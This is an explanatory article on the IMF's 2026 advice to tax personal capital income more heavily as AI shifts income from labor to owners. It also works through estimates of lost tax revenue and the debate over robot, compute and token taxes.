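# The IMF's 2026 advice to tax personal capital income more heavily as AI shifts income away from labor

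## What the IMF advised in 2026, and the tax terms needed to follow it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to member countries in financial trouble and advises all members on economic policy. In October 2026 it advised governments to prepare for a fall in taxable income from work by strengthening the taxes that individuals pay on profits, interest and dividends. It did not propose an AI-specific tax, meaning a tax on AI or automation itself, such as a levy on robots or computing power. This wording comes from press coverage, not from the IMF. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026), a Rio Times report of November 7, summarized the IMF as proposing no AI tax but saying that tax systems need to adapt because AI may shrink taxable income.

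The advice stems from a worry that AI could reduce tax revenue. Governments in advanced economies depend heavily on taxes on work, which bring in two-thirds of federal revenue in the United States, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). An employer that replaces some of its staff with software stops paying their wages and, if the software costs less, keeps the difference as profit. The economy may then produce as much as before, or more, while the government collects less, because the money now goes to owners and tax law treats their income differently from wages.

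### Whose advice it is

IMF staff economists write most of the organization's publications. The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, heads its management, and the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments, takes the formal decisions. A recommendation's weight depends on which of them makes it, and IMF reports usually include a disclaimer identifying whose views they present. For example, the Executive Directors discussed the October edition of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF's twice-yearly survey of the world economy, on September 28, but the disclaimer attributes its views to the staff and not necessarily to the directors or their governments.

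The press wording of the AI tax advice comes without a title, authors or a disclaimer of this sort. Anyone citing it in a budget paper should therefore treat it as the view of IMF staff or management, not one that member governments have endorsed, unless the underlying IMF document shows otherwise. The verb "strengthen" is also ambiguous. A government can strengthen a tax by raising the rate, removing exemptions or collecting more of what people already owe, and these would be very different bills.

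The IMF's general advice usually reaches a particular finance ministry through an Article IV report, the IMF's regular review of a member country's economy. Regfollower reported that Oxfam counted 1,049 tax recommendations in a set of these reports, of which only 30 concerned net wealth taxes or the taxation of capital gains. Oxfam campaigns for heavier taxes on wealth. Its count also leaves out taxes on interest and dividends, so it does not cover everything the IMF now recommends. The count does suggest that country teams seldom pressed for heavier taxes on wealth or capital gains in the reports Oxfam examined.

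### What else the IMF said that month

On October 12, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, Georgieva called AI's effect on jobs and taxes a "slow-moving tsunami" and warned that the technology could shift the economy toward capital and away from labor (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). Three days later, also during the meetings, Georgieva (2026) asked governments in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* to reexamine their medium-term budget plans, because AI may raise growth but "could also reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base."

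Her main recommendation on taxes was neutrality, meaning that tax systems should neither unduly favor automation nor hold it back. A system favors automation when, for example, an employer owes payroll tax on every worker but can deduct the full price of a machine in the year of purchase. A levy on computing power discourages automation. Neutrality is consistent with the refusal to propose an AI tax, but it does not determine how much a government should tax a saver's dividends, so the advice on personal taxes needs a separate justification.

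Georgieva wrote that it is too early to predict AI's toll on employment and that there is no apparent impact on the job market so far, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. The tax advice is therefore a precaution against a revenue loss that has not yet appeared in public budgets.

The Bangkok meetings also included a session called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era". According to *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026), an article in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews, the organizers asked the speakers whether tax systems should change at all, where the large technology companies should pay tax on their profits, whether governments should rely more on taxing labor or capital, and whether they should put a special charge on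 computing, energy or AI subscriptions. These questions were not IMF advice, and the revenue estimates presented at the session came from Adrian Brown, who runs the Windfall Trust, not from the IMF. But the session shows that an AI-specific tax was still open for discussion at the IMF's own meetings in the same month that the IMF declined to propose one.

The IMF's AI advice is separate from its main tax publication of the same month, the October *Fiscal Monitor*, titled *Taxing Better to Boost Growth*. In the IMF's announcement of that report, *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Rodrigo Valdes, director of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, argued for removing tax distortions that make the economy less efficient. Neither the announcement nor Lawder's Reuters summary, *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (2026), mentions AI.

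The *Fiscal Monitor* is still relevant to the AI advice because both concern the taxation of capital. Lawder reports that typical corporate income taxes, which companies pay on their profits, raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average, partly because companies cannot fully deduct what they invest. The remedy in the IMF's research is to let companies deduct investment costs immediately and to keep taxing economic rents, which are returns above the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. A government could follow both pieces of advice by taxing companies' investment lightly and taxing the people who receive the income. The two conflict in one respect, because a personal tax on interest falls largely on the ordinary reward for saving, which is close to the kind of return that immediate deduction is meant to spare.

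### What the IMF staff recommended in 2024

Most of the advice predates 2026. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo and colleagues, June 2024) examines how governments could use taxes and public spending to spread the benefits of AI systems that produce text, images and other content. It is a staff discussion note, a format IMF economists use to publish research with policy recommendations. Part of the note compares a tax on automation with a tax on labor income as ways to pay for unemployment support.

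In the note, the IMF advised against taxing investment in AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*. It suggested higher taxes on capital income, through both corporation tax and personal taxes on interest, dividends and capital gains. It also suggested that governments consider taxes on excess profits and a green levy to account for AI's carbon emissions.

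*Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), an IMF blog post from the same month reprinted by Global Issues, recommended stronger taxes on capital income to maintain revenue if workers' share of national income keeps shrinking, and to counter the widening gap in wealth. The post also called on governments to reconsider corporate tax systems that inefficiently favor the rapid displacement of workers. It added that corporate taxes in many emerging and developing countries do the opposite, discouraging automation and so holding back investment those countries need to catch up.

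The 2024 and 2026 positions share two main points: no special tax on AI, and more tax on income from capital. The reasoning about the tax base was also in place by 2024. In 2024, however, the staff named corporation tax and excess profits taxes alongside personal taxes, whereas the 2026 advice, as reported, concerns individuals. The staff also named capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets such as shares. The 2026 wording instead has "profits", which might or might not include such gains. A journalist's abbreviation could explain either difference, so neither is good evidence that the IMF changed its mind. Whether the advice covers capital gains is worth settling before anyone drafts a law, because a fast-growing company often pays small dividends or none, and its owners get most of their return from the rising share price.

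The IMF returned to the subject between those two dates, with a workshop on AI's economic and financial effects on December 10 and 11, 2025, organized with the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the workshop's scenario exercise, which experts from the Windfall Trust helped design. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays a Bloomberg report, describes a closed IMF simulation in Washington in late 2025 with about 50 participants, including people from Google DeepMind, RAND and the US Federal Reserve Board. The experts' options for making up lost revenue included higher taxes on wealth, luxury goods and consumption, a review of corporate taxation, and separate taxes on the use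 of AI or on computing power. The IMF's 2026 advice includes only some of these options.

### One household, and the taxes on its income

The following example uses invented figures to explain the remaining terms. One partner in a couple works for an employer, and the other runs a small bicycle-repair firm that earns 50,000 a year after parts, rent and other costs. Hiring someone to do the second partner's work would cost 35,000 a year. The couple also have 20,000 in a savings account that pays 3 percent, and shares worth 50,000 in a foreign software company.

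| Source of income | Amount in the year | Kind of income |
|---|---|---|
| Wage from the employer | 60,000 | Labor |
| Repair firm: pay for the owner's work | 35,000 | Labor |
| Repair firm: profit beyond that pay | 15,000 | Capital |
| Interest on the savings account | 600 | Capital |
| Dividends on the shares | 1,000 | Capital |
| Rise in the value of the shares, not sold | 4,000 | Capital |

Labor income is pay for work, including the part of a business owner's earnings that pays for the owner's own hours. Capital income is income from owning something. The repair firm produces both, and its accounts don't separate them. The figure of 35,000 is an estimate, and if the two kinds of income are taxed at different rates, the owner has a reason to skew it to lower the tax bill.

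The labor share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers. National accounts do not count a rise in share prices as income, so the couple's 4,000 gain is excluded. Of the remaining 111,600, they receive 95,000, or 85 percent, for work. Economists warn that AI may lower the equivalent percentage for the whole country.

A tax base is the total amount to which a tax rate applies. With a 20 percent tax on interest, the base here is 600 and the tax is 120. A base can shrink even if the rate doesn't change. Suppose the employer gives part of the first partner's work to an AI system and cuts the wage from 60,000 to 40,000. With a 30 percent tax on wages, the government loses 6,000. If the system costs almost nothing to run, the employer's profit rises by 20,000. If the government collects 15 percent of that profit, from the company or its owners, it recovers 3,000 and is still 3,000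 short.

A company pays corporate income tax, while its owners pay personal capital income tax. Suppose the couple's share of the software company's profit is 2,500. The company pays 20 percent corporate income tax on it, or 500. Of the remaining 2,000, it pays out 1,000 as a dividend and keeps 1,000 to invest, which helps raise the share price. The couple then owe 20 percent personal tax on the dividend, or 200. The 2026 advice, as reported, concerns the 200 in personal tax, not the 500 in corporate tax. If the repair firm is not legally a company, its whole profit goes on the owner's personal tax return, and there is no corporate income tax.

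The two taxes on the software company's profit also go to different governments. A country that taxes by source taxes profit where it arises, so the company's home country collects the 500. A country that taxes by residence taxes people who live there on their income from anywhere in the world, so the couple's own country collects the 200. (In practice the company's country often takes a slice of the dividend as well, and the couple's country gives credit for it.)

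Multinational companies can avoid much of the first of these taxes. Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates* reports that these companies account for more than 20 percent of world output, and that the October *World Economic Outlook* has a chapter on how they move profits and investments between countries to pay less tax. A company may be able to shift profit by transferring a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, while the couple would have to emigrate or hide the shares to escape the 200. This is an argument for taxing owners where they live, if the tax authority can find out what they own.

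Taxing dividends more heavily by residence will raise little from the new income in countries where few residents own shares in the businesses that gain from AI, a limit that matters for most of the IMF's members. In Bangkok, Brown described companies that use AI to work more efficiently while part of the resulting income flows to developers abroad, bangkokbiznews reported. The country where those companies operate loses wage tax, and it can make up the loss through personal taxes only to the extent that its residents hold shares in the businesses that gain, whether at home or abroad. According to InternetUA, the IMF has warned that the countries most at risk are those that mainly use AI without developing it, which means most countries other than the United States and China.

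## Estimating how much labor tax revenue is at risk

A finance ministry can get a first estimate of the loss from one line of arithmetic:

revenue as a share of GDP = (labor tax rate × labor share) + (capital tax rate × capital share)

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The capital share is the part of GDP that does not go to workers. The two rates are effective tax rates, meaning the share of their income that people and companies pay in tax once deductions, exemptions and delay are taken into account. They are usually lower than the rates in the law.

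A hypothetical country taxes labor income at an effective rate of 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and its labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent.

| Case | Tax from labor (% of GDP) | Tax from capital (% of GDP) | Total (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share 60% | 21.0 | 8.0 | 29.0 |
| Labor share 50% | 17.5 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Labor share 50%, half of the new capital income escapes tax | 17.5 | 9.0 | 26.5 |
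| Labor share 50%, capital rate raised to 23% | 17.5 | 11.5 | 29.0 |

The 10-point fall in the labor share reduces labor tax revenue by 3.5 points of GDP and raises capital tax revenue by 2 points. The net loss of 1.5 points equals that fall multiplied by the 15-percentage-point gap between the two tax rates. A country that taxed both kinds of income at the same effective rate would lose no revenue, however far the labor share fell.

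To collect as much money as before, the government needs GDP to be about 5.5 percent larger (29 / 27.5 = 1.055) or has to raise the capital rate to 23 percent. If half of the new capital income escapes tax, because it goes to foreign owners or consists of gains on shares that nobody has sold, GDP has to be 9.4 percent larger, or the rate on the capital income the government can still tax has to rise to almost 26 percent.

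These averages leave out part of the risk. Under a progressive income tax, the government loses more revenue when a lawyer's salary disappears than when a cashier's does, even if the labor share falls by the same amount. The formula also has no separate term for consumption taxes, but a ministry can add them to the two rates, with a smaller addition for capital because wealthy owners save more of their income.

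### How wide the gap between the two rates is

Estimates of the gap differ considerably, and so do the resulting estimates of lost revenue. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how heavily the United States would tax the extra capital income that AI creates. They assume that half of it comes from new investments that earn just enough to cover their funding costs. For these investments they use a tax rate of 10 percent, a rough average of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates of about 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for commercial buildings.

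The other half comes from existing assets and from profits above the normal return. Companies pay 21 percent on this income. Shareholders then pay an effective 9 percent on the rest, which accounts for gains on which they defer tax or that they pass on untaxed to their heirs, so the combined rate is 28 percent. The average rate across the two halves is 19 percent, and an allowance for evasion lowers it to 15 percent. The richest fifth of households pay an average rate of 25.9 percent on all their income. If the formula used that as the labor rate and 15 percent as the capital rate, a 10-point fall in the labor share would cost about 1.1 percent of GDP.

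The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated a wider gap, with effective rates of around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. At those rates, the same shift would cost 2 percent of GDP. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes the comparison, partly because employers already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. On that view, letting a company deduct a machine immediately does not favor capital. The 5 percent figure is also a poor input for the formula because it leaves out the profits established companies earn on everything else they own. A ministry should calculate its own two rates from tax records and national accounts before adopting any estimate of the loss.

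### What the published models estimate

In a November 2026 brief from the research organization RAND, Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be among the hardest hit. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a longer RAND report from August, applies the same framework to a case in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce and to a hypothetical case in which it replaces all human labor. The framework's two variables are whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the companies that own AI charge monopoly prices or about what it costs to run.

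If AI companies have monopoly power, most of the lost wages become profit. Price and Suresh find that corporate tax rates would then have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. If AI is cheap, new competitors undercut existing businesses, prices fall, and corporate tax receipts may shrink along with wage taxes. The IMF's advice works less well in this second case, because a heavier tax on owners raises little when owners do not earn more. Re-employment helps restore revenue, but not immediately. Even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a budget shock equivalent to a recession.

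They also report that individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, while Wenger's brief puts the share from labor at two-thirds. The lower figure is the safer estimate for labor taxes, because individual income tax also applies to interest, dividends and capital gains.

The Windfall Trust has modeled an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its founder, Adrian Brown, told the IMF session in Bangkok that if AI displaced 30 percent of workers over ten years, government revenue would fall by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent if profits also moved abroad, bangkokbiznews reported. Extra welfare spending would push the total strain into double digits. The 30 percent is an assumption, not a forecast. Measured the same way, as a share of revenue rather than GDP, the losses in the example above are about 5 percent, or about 9 percent when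 half the new capital income escapes.

A loss of 3 to 4 percent looks small for an economy in which AI displaces 30 percent of workers. It can be that small only if most of those workers find new jobs, or if growth and taxes on profits replace most of the tax they used to pay. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumptions about new jobs and growth as on the 30 percent displacement figure.

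In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues give the trust's full range across six scenarios. Total revenue over ten years is roughly flat under the most favorable assumptions and up to 15 percent lower under the least favorable. Net of relatively modest spending on displaced workers, the worst result is a 28 percent decline. They do not present these results as predictions, and they offer an interactive simulator where a ministry can enter its own assumptions. They also describe a loss that the formula leaves out. When AI makes a service cheap or free, consumers gain, but no one receives income that the government can tax.

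The IMF's scenario exercise produced no revenue estimate. In the resulting note, Barhoumi and colleagues compare two five-year scenarios. Both assume that by the early 2030s AI will be able to do a wide range of mental and physical work. In the baseline, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its adoption. In the "runaway" scenario, companies adopt it quickly across the economy. Even after allowing for higher pay for some workers who keep their jobs, participants expected the labor tax base to shrink, especially in the runaway scenario.

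The note is useful to a ministry mainly for its reasoning. It warns that higher corporate taxes may recover only part of the lost revenue, because capital is mobile and countries compete for it. It recommends "strengthening capital income taxation at the individual level" and avoiding blunt robot taxes. This is very close to the advice the press reported in October. The note, dated April 2026, presents its authors' own views.

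### Whether the labor share will fall

The losses in these models depend on income moving from workers to owners. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued in May 2026 that this is unlikely. According to ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, most displaced workers will move into other occupations, including some that AI creates, as workers did after the arrival of industrial machinery, computers and the internet. Throughout those changes, from the 1950s to 2023, the US labor share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent.

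To support the argument, ITIF calculates how far the labor share would have to fall for tax revenue to shrink. It starts with a labor share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which ordinary growth would raise to about $4.9 trillion in a year. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent within that year. To hold revenue below $4.7 trillion, the share would have to keep falling every year, reaching about 21 percent by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year.

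This calculation works against ITIF's case in one respect, because it subtracts the lost tax on wages and adds nothing for tax on the profits that replace them. Its weakness is that ITIF asks whether revenue falls in dollars, even though pensions, public salaries and health costs rise with prices and incomes. A government that still collected $4.7 trillion after ten years would be in serious trouble. GDP in the model grows by roughly half over the decade, so revenue would have to shrink by about a third relative to GDP before ITIF counted the tax base as eroded. Even the one-year drop to 52 percent leaves the government about 4 percent short of what it would otherwise have collected.

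ITIF's historical evidence is stronger than its arithmetic, but it concerns whether people find work, and the tax base also depends on what the work pays. Barhoumi and colleagues give the example of taxi driving, which satellite navigation made easier to enter. That kind of change raises employment while holding down or reducing pay. Automating the simpler parts of a job, as proofreading software does, can instead leave fewer workers with higher wages. Employment totals cannot show which effect is larger.

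ITIF's second objection is that higher taxes on capital income would lower the return on investment and so discourage companies from building AI infrastructure and funding research. That is a reason to design such taxes carefully, but it has no bearing on how much labor tax revenue is at risk.

Recent US figures are less reassuring than ITIF's long-run average. Labor's share of output outside farming fell to 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since official records began in 1947, according to Altiorem, a library of financial research. ITIF's 57 percent for 2023 comes from a different measure, so the two figures can't be compared directly. *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (Hindustan Times, October 1, 2026) reported that companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year. Taxing the whole increase at the 21 percent federal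 rate would raise about $250 billion, but deductions and foreign earnings make the true figure lower.

A record-low labor share and rapidly rising profits are consistent with the IMF's premise, but an investment boom or a rise in companies' pricing power could also produce them without AI replacing anyone.

There is less evidence on employment. In June, the US magazine Reason (2026) described two possible patterns. The first, large layoffs in industries that use AI heavily, had not happened but might leave 2 to 3 million people jobless at a time. The second, a drop in entry-level openings in selected industries, was beginning. If it continued, 4 to 5 million younger people might start out in lower-skilled jobs at lower pay, or find no work at all. That would reduce tax revenue for years, even with few layoffs.

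Longer-term forecasts depend heavily on how capable AI becomes. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a survey of economists who considered a future in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, their median forecast was that 55 percent of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. The rate has not been below 60 percent since the 1960s. The researchers attributed roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and the rest to aging and other trends.

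A fall in the labor share is therefore plausible enough to plan for. The latest US data suggest a decline, but they do not yet show that AI is causing it.

### Whether growth would cover the loss

AI could lower revenue as a share of GDP and still raise GDP enough to improve public finances. This is a popular hope in indebted countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' September 2026 podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examines US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that growth is the only way out of debt.

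In a rapid-growth scenario from the Budget Lab at Yale University, US GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year while the labor share falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher than it would otherwise be, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times as much. If AI adds only slightly to growth, revenue barely changes. Third Way, a US think tank, cites a Budget Lab estimate that AI could reduce deficits by 1.6 percent of GDP in favorable conditions, but by only half that after allowing for labor market disruption and spending on displaced workers.

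Dynan and colleagues start from the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent 30 years later. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. At the end of the 30 years, GDP is 16 percent larger than projected and debt is lower by 39 percentage points of GDP.

Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those 39 points. Thirty come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For instance, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would let this continue for decades, since US revenue and much of US spending have shown no long-term trend relative to GDP. If Congress raised benefits and other spending to keep pace with the economy, much of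 the improvement would disappear.

The most extreme scenario is closest to the IMF's concern. It assumes that productivity growth rises by a full percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Debt is then 49 points of GDP lower than projected after three decades. If the same households received the extra income as a mixture of wages and capital income, and paid their average rate of 25.9 percent on it, debt would be 94 points lower. The lighter taxation of capital therefore adds 45 points of GDP to the debt.

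Even that covers only tax on the new income that AI generates, and leaves out the tax lost when displaced workers' existing wages turn into profits. Dynan and colleagues suggest that this loss might be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid, because such workers pay little federal income tax. The RAND researchers expect AI to displace highly paid workers, in which case the loss would be large. A government can check which applies in its own country by looking at who is losing work.

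Gordon and Patel draw a different lesson from the same scenarios in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center. They consider widespread job loss less certain than the danger from federal debt. Even in the best case, the debt would reach about 126 percent of GDP, above its peak after the Second World War. They recommend taxing capital income more effectively to help with the debt now and, if necessary, with displaced workers later. By this argument, the reform is worthwhile even if the labor share never falls.

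One of their subheadings, that debt falls most when income shifts from labor to capital, could mislead a reader. In the paper they rely on, debt falls sharply in that scenario because AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the others. The shift to capital cancels about half of the benefit.

Population aging already threatens tax revenue in other countries. According to Regfollower, an OECD working paper from June estimates that aging could reduce the ratio, apparently of tax revenue to GDP, by an average of one percentage point by 2060, and by more than two points in over ten countries. At the rates in the example above, the labor share would have to fall by almost 7 points to reduce the ratio by one point.

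### What a finance ministry should track

A ministry that watches only its total receipts is likely to notice the shift away from labor income late. Suppose GDP in the example country grows from 1,000 to 1,150 in three years while the labor share falls from 60 to 56 percent. Tax from labor rises from 210 to about 225, tax from capital from 80 to 101, and the total from 290 to 327. Both taxes raise more money, but total revenue falls from 29 to 28.4 percent of GDP, and the government collects about 7 less than it would have with an unchanged labor share.

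The most useful early indicator is the income tax and social contributions that employers withhold from wages, as a share of GDP. Employers pay these monthly or quarterly, so the ministry sees them long before annual tax returns. It should adjust the figure for changes in tax law and break it down by industry and pay level. If RAND is right about who will lose work, the tax withheld will fall first among well-paid office staff. If the drop in entry-level hiring matters more, the decline will appear as fewer young people earning a taxable wage.

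The ministry also needs the labor share, including an estimate of self-employed people's labor income. It should also track the percentage of profits, interest, dividends and capital gains it collects in tax, which shows whether capital taxes are making up for lost labor tax revenue. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend tracking AI investment, prices, adoption and use, along with different occupations' exposure to AI, as close to real time as possible. Those data can connect a change in wages to AI, which tax data alone cannot do.

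Several other causes can reduce wage taxes relative to GDP, and the combination of readings helps to tell them apart.

| Reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wage taxes, profits and output all fall | Recession |
| Wage taxes fall relative to GDP, but wages do not | Tax cut or weaker collection |
| Fewer people work, mainly because more have reached retirement age | Aging |
| Wages fall relative to GDP while output and profits rise, in all industries alike | Shift to capital, perhaps unrelated to AI |
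| The same, but mostly in industries and occupations that use AI heavily | Erosion of the kind the IMF expects |

Any warning threshold is a matter of judgment, but a reasonable one is a labor share that falls by one percentage point a year for three years while the economy grows, with the decline concentrated where AI use is highest. That decline would be far faster than the historical US average, and by the end of the third year the example country would be losing revenue equal to about 0.45 percent of GDP a year. A one-year decline would not be enough, since the labor share moves with the business cycle.

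The ministry should also compare taxes by the year in which the income was earned. Employers hand over wage tax within weeks, while companies and shareholders often settle their final bills after the year ends. Early in a shift from wages to profits, cash receipts will overstate the revenue loss because some of the tax on profits will arrive a year later.

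## Deciding whether to tax AI or the income of its owners

A government that loses wage tax revenue to AI can tax the technology itself or the incomes of the people who own it. The IMF prefers to tax the owners' incomes. Taxes on the technology include an automation or robot tax on machines and software that replace workers, a compute tax on the computing power that AI uses, and a token tax on the use of AI models, which companies measure and bill in tokens (small units of text or other data).

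Suppose an employer pays a clerk 100 a year to process invoices, and an AI service could do the same work for 95. A 10 percent tax raises the price of the service to 104.50, so the employer keeps the clerk and the government collects nothing. If the service costs only 60, the tax raises its price to 66. The employer still switches, the clerk loses the job and the government collects 6. Gordon and Patel see this trade-off in AI taxes generally: a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI adoption.

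### Why economists resist taxing a tool of production

If another employer would pay 100 for the clerk's work, the economy loses 5 a year by keeping the clerk on invoices, a job that could be done for 95. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees developed this idea into a general result called production efficiency. It says that even a government that must distort some choices to raise revenue should tax what people earn and buy, and leave businesses' choice of tools undistorted. Under the result's assumptions, those taxes can redistribute income just as well as a tax on tools, and because production stays efficient, there is more income to redistribute.

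In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, IMF staff concluded that governments should not impose a special tax on AI, robots or other labor-replacing technology, and should apply the same marginal effective tax rate to every kind of investment. This rate measures how much taxes raise the return an investment must earn to break even.

The case for production efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The government must be able to set a separate tax on each thing people buy and each kind of work they sell. It must also be able to tax away pure profits, unless competition has already removed them. Prices must reflect true costs, which means, among other things, that a displaced clerk soon finds work of similar value. None of these conditions holds exactly. An income tax does not distinguish between a full-time clerk and a part-time lawyer who earn the same amount, AI companies may earn large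 profits from market power, and displaced workers can spend months without a job. Production efficiency is a sensible default, but a supporter of an AI tax can challenge it on any of these points.

The result also applies only to tools of production. A household that pays for a chatbot to plan its holidays is consuming, so a tax on that subscription resembles a tax on any other purchase. In an article for Brookings, a US think tank, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as capital, and prefer to tax the services. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.) A token tax limited to consumers would be consistent with Diamond and Mirrlees, but it would not cover the invoice service that replaced the clerk. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxing highly capable AI systems on the resources they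 accumulate may become desirable in the longer term.

### What would count as AI

Tax codes sort business assets by how long they last and similar characteristics, not by which jobs they take over. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, raised this problem in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) by asking, "What counts as one robot?" The table shows how three possible taxes would apply to four cases.

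| Case | Tax on employers that replace workers | Token tax at the point of sale | Compute tax on domestic data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Applies if it replaced bookkeepers | Applies only to built-in AI features | Negligible |
| Coding assistant | Unclear | Applies | Applies if the model runs in the country |
| Warehouse robot | Applies if the employer had workers to replace | Usually does not apply | Negligible |
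| Model run overseas | Depends on how the local employer uses it | Applies if the foreign seller registers and pays | Does not apply |

Spreadsheets took over work that bookkeepers did by hand, but few people would want to tax them as automation. To exclude them, a tax on AI has to distinguish AI from ordinary software, and software companies now sell both in one subscription. If the tax covers only the AI features, the seller has to split a single price into taxed and untaxed parts, and it has an incentive to make the taxed part small.

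A coding assistant may lead one company to hire fewer junior programmers while helping programmers elsewhere earn more. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) describe a similar case, in which a law firm hires fewer new associates and paralegals without dismissing anyone. Tax inspectors can compare two payrolls, but they cannot see whom a firm would have hired without AI. If a payroll shrinks, they would still have to rule out a recession, outsourcing, a merger or falling demand as the cause.

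Even warehouse robots, which look easier to tax, are hard to tax consistently. If a company installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people, lawmakers can tie a tax to the fall in its payroll. But a new competitor that opens with robots has no one to replace and would owe nothing. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that to treat both companies alike, Congress would have to define the kinds of work that people could do and tax any company that uses machines for that work. That definition would not last long, because views about which tasks belong to people keep changing.

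Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, would instead assign the robot an imputed income roughly equal to the salary of the person it replaced, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. This is workable for a machine that does one forklift driver's job, but much harder for a system that does small parts of 30 different jobs, or work that nobody did before.

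A token tax applies to all AI use, so nobody has to determine who lost a job to AI. AI companies already count tokens for billing. But Wamhoff and colleagues warn that each company defines its own tokens, and the same prompt can produce a different count on each model. If the tax were a fixed charge per token, a company could lower its tax by switching to larger tokens. Taxing the price of the tokens or the company's AI revenue avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide which revenue comes from AI.

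### Whether the activity would move, and who would pay

A compute tax is hardest to apply to a model run overseas. Customers do not need to know where a data center is, so a company can build its next one in a country without the tax and still serve them. IMF staff gave this mobility as one of their practical reasons for rejecting a special AI tax.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting a token tax at the point of sale, so that the revenue goes to the country where people use AI, wherever the model runs. That matters most for countries that use AI without developing it. Taxing at the point of sale is also supporters' best answer to the objection that AI companies could avoid the tax by running their models abroad.

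The British political scientist Ben Ansell proposed a tax on AI tokens in *Taxing times*, an August 2026 paper for IPPR, a think tank close to the new prime minister's team. According to The National (2026), the paper concedes that British companies paying the tax could lose business to foreign rivals that do not. Britain would also have to ask AI companies in the United States and China to submit to continuous audits to help it raise revenue. Ansell therefore expects the tax to need international cooperation. For the near term, the paper suggests taxing capital gains at income tax rates, which is much closer to the IMF's advice.

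Trade policy is a further obstacle. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the United States has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. A national token tax that fell mainly on American companies would invite the same response. British campaign groups still want the government to extend its digital services tax to AI companies, according to Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026).

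When a company pays a tax, its customers, workers or shareholders ultimately bear the cost. If several AI companies compete and charge little more than their costs, they will pass most of a token tax on to customers. An accounting firm that uses their models will then raise its fees, hold down pay or accept a lower profit. An AI company's shareholders are likely to bear much of the tax only if the company has enough market power to earn large profits. Lawmakers therefore cannot rely on a token tax to make AI's owners pay.

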